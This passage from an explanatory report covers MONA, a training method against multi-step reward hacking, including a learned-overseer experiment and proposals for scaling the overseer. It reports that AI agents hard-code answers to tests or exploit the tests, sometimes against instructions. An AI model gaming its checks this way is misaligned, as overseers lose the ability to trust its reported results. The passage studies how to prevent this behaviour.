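The paper advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, where developers could usually notice and fix reward hacking. Shah wrote at the time that there was little serious hacking. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents now often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work or exploit the tests themselves, sometimes despite instructions not to. This strengthens the case for trying MONA, though MONA would help only with hacks that take several steps, because an agent that cheats within one scored step would still get the reward.

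### Replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one

In the camera experiments, the approval came from a known expert, sometimes with noise added. In most real tasks, it would have to come from a person or a learned model. Heath built a simple learned overseer for the camera world. One classifier predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, and another predicted how likely it was to lead to hacking. The approval was the first prediction minus the second.

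The best run produced no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of trials. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run. An agent that usually fails at its task has little opportunity to hack it, so the absence of hacking may reflect incompetence rather than good oversight. Heath's results can't show whether longer training would make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

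A commenter on the blog post suggested using copies of the agent as judges and giving them more time to think, so that the overseer would improve along with the agent, as in iterated amplification. Another proposed that copies of the agent debate which of two next steps is better. People would read the arguments and choose a step, a judge would learn to imitate their choices, and its scores would serve as the approval. People would also mark down any step they couldn't follow, even if it was correct. Neither commenter reported an experiment.

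The MONA team also chose the original tasks because they make hacking easy to produce. Lindner told AXRP that nobody would build a real coding agent the way the test-writing experiment did. The team had tried more realistic tasks, but even ordinary reinforcement learning over several steps rarely worked with language models then. He expected such experiments to be much easier by 2025. He most wanted to see MONA tested on an agent that developers were trying to make as useful as possible.
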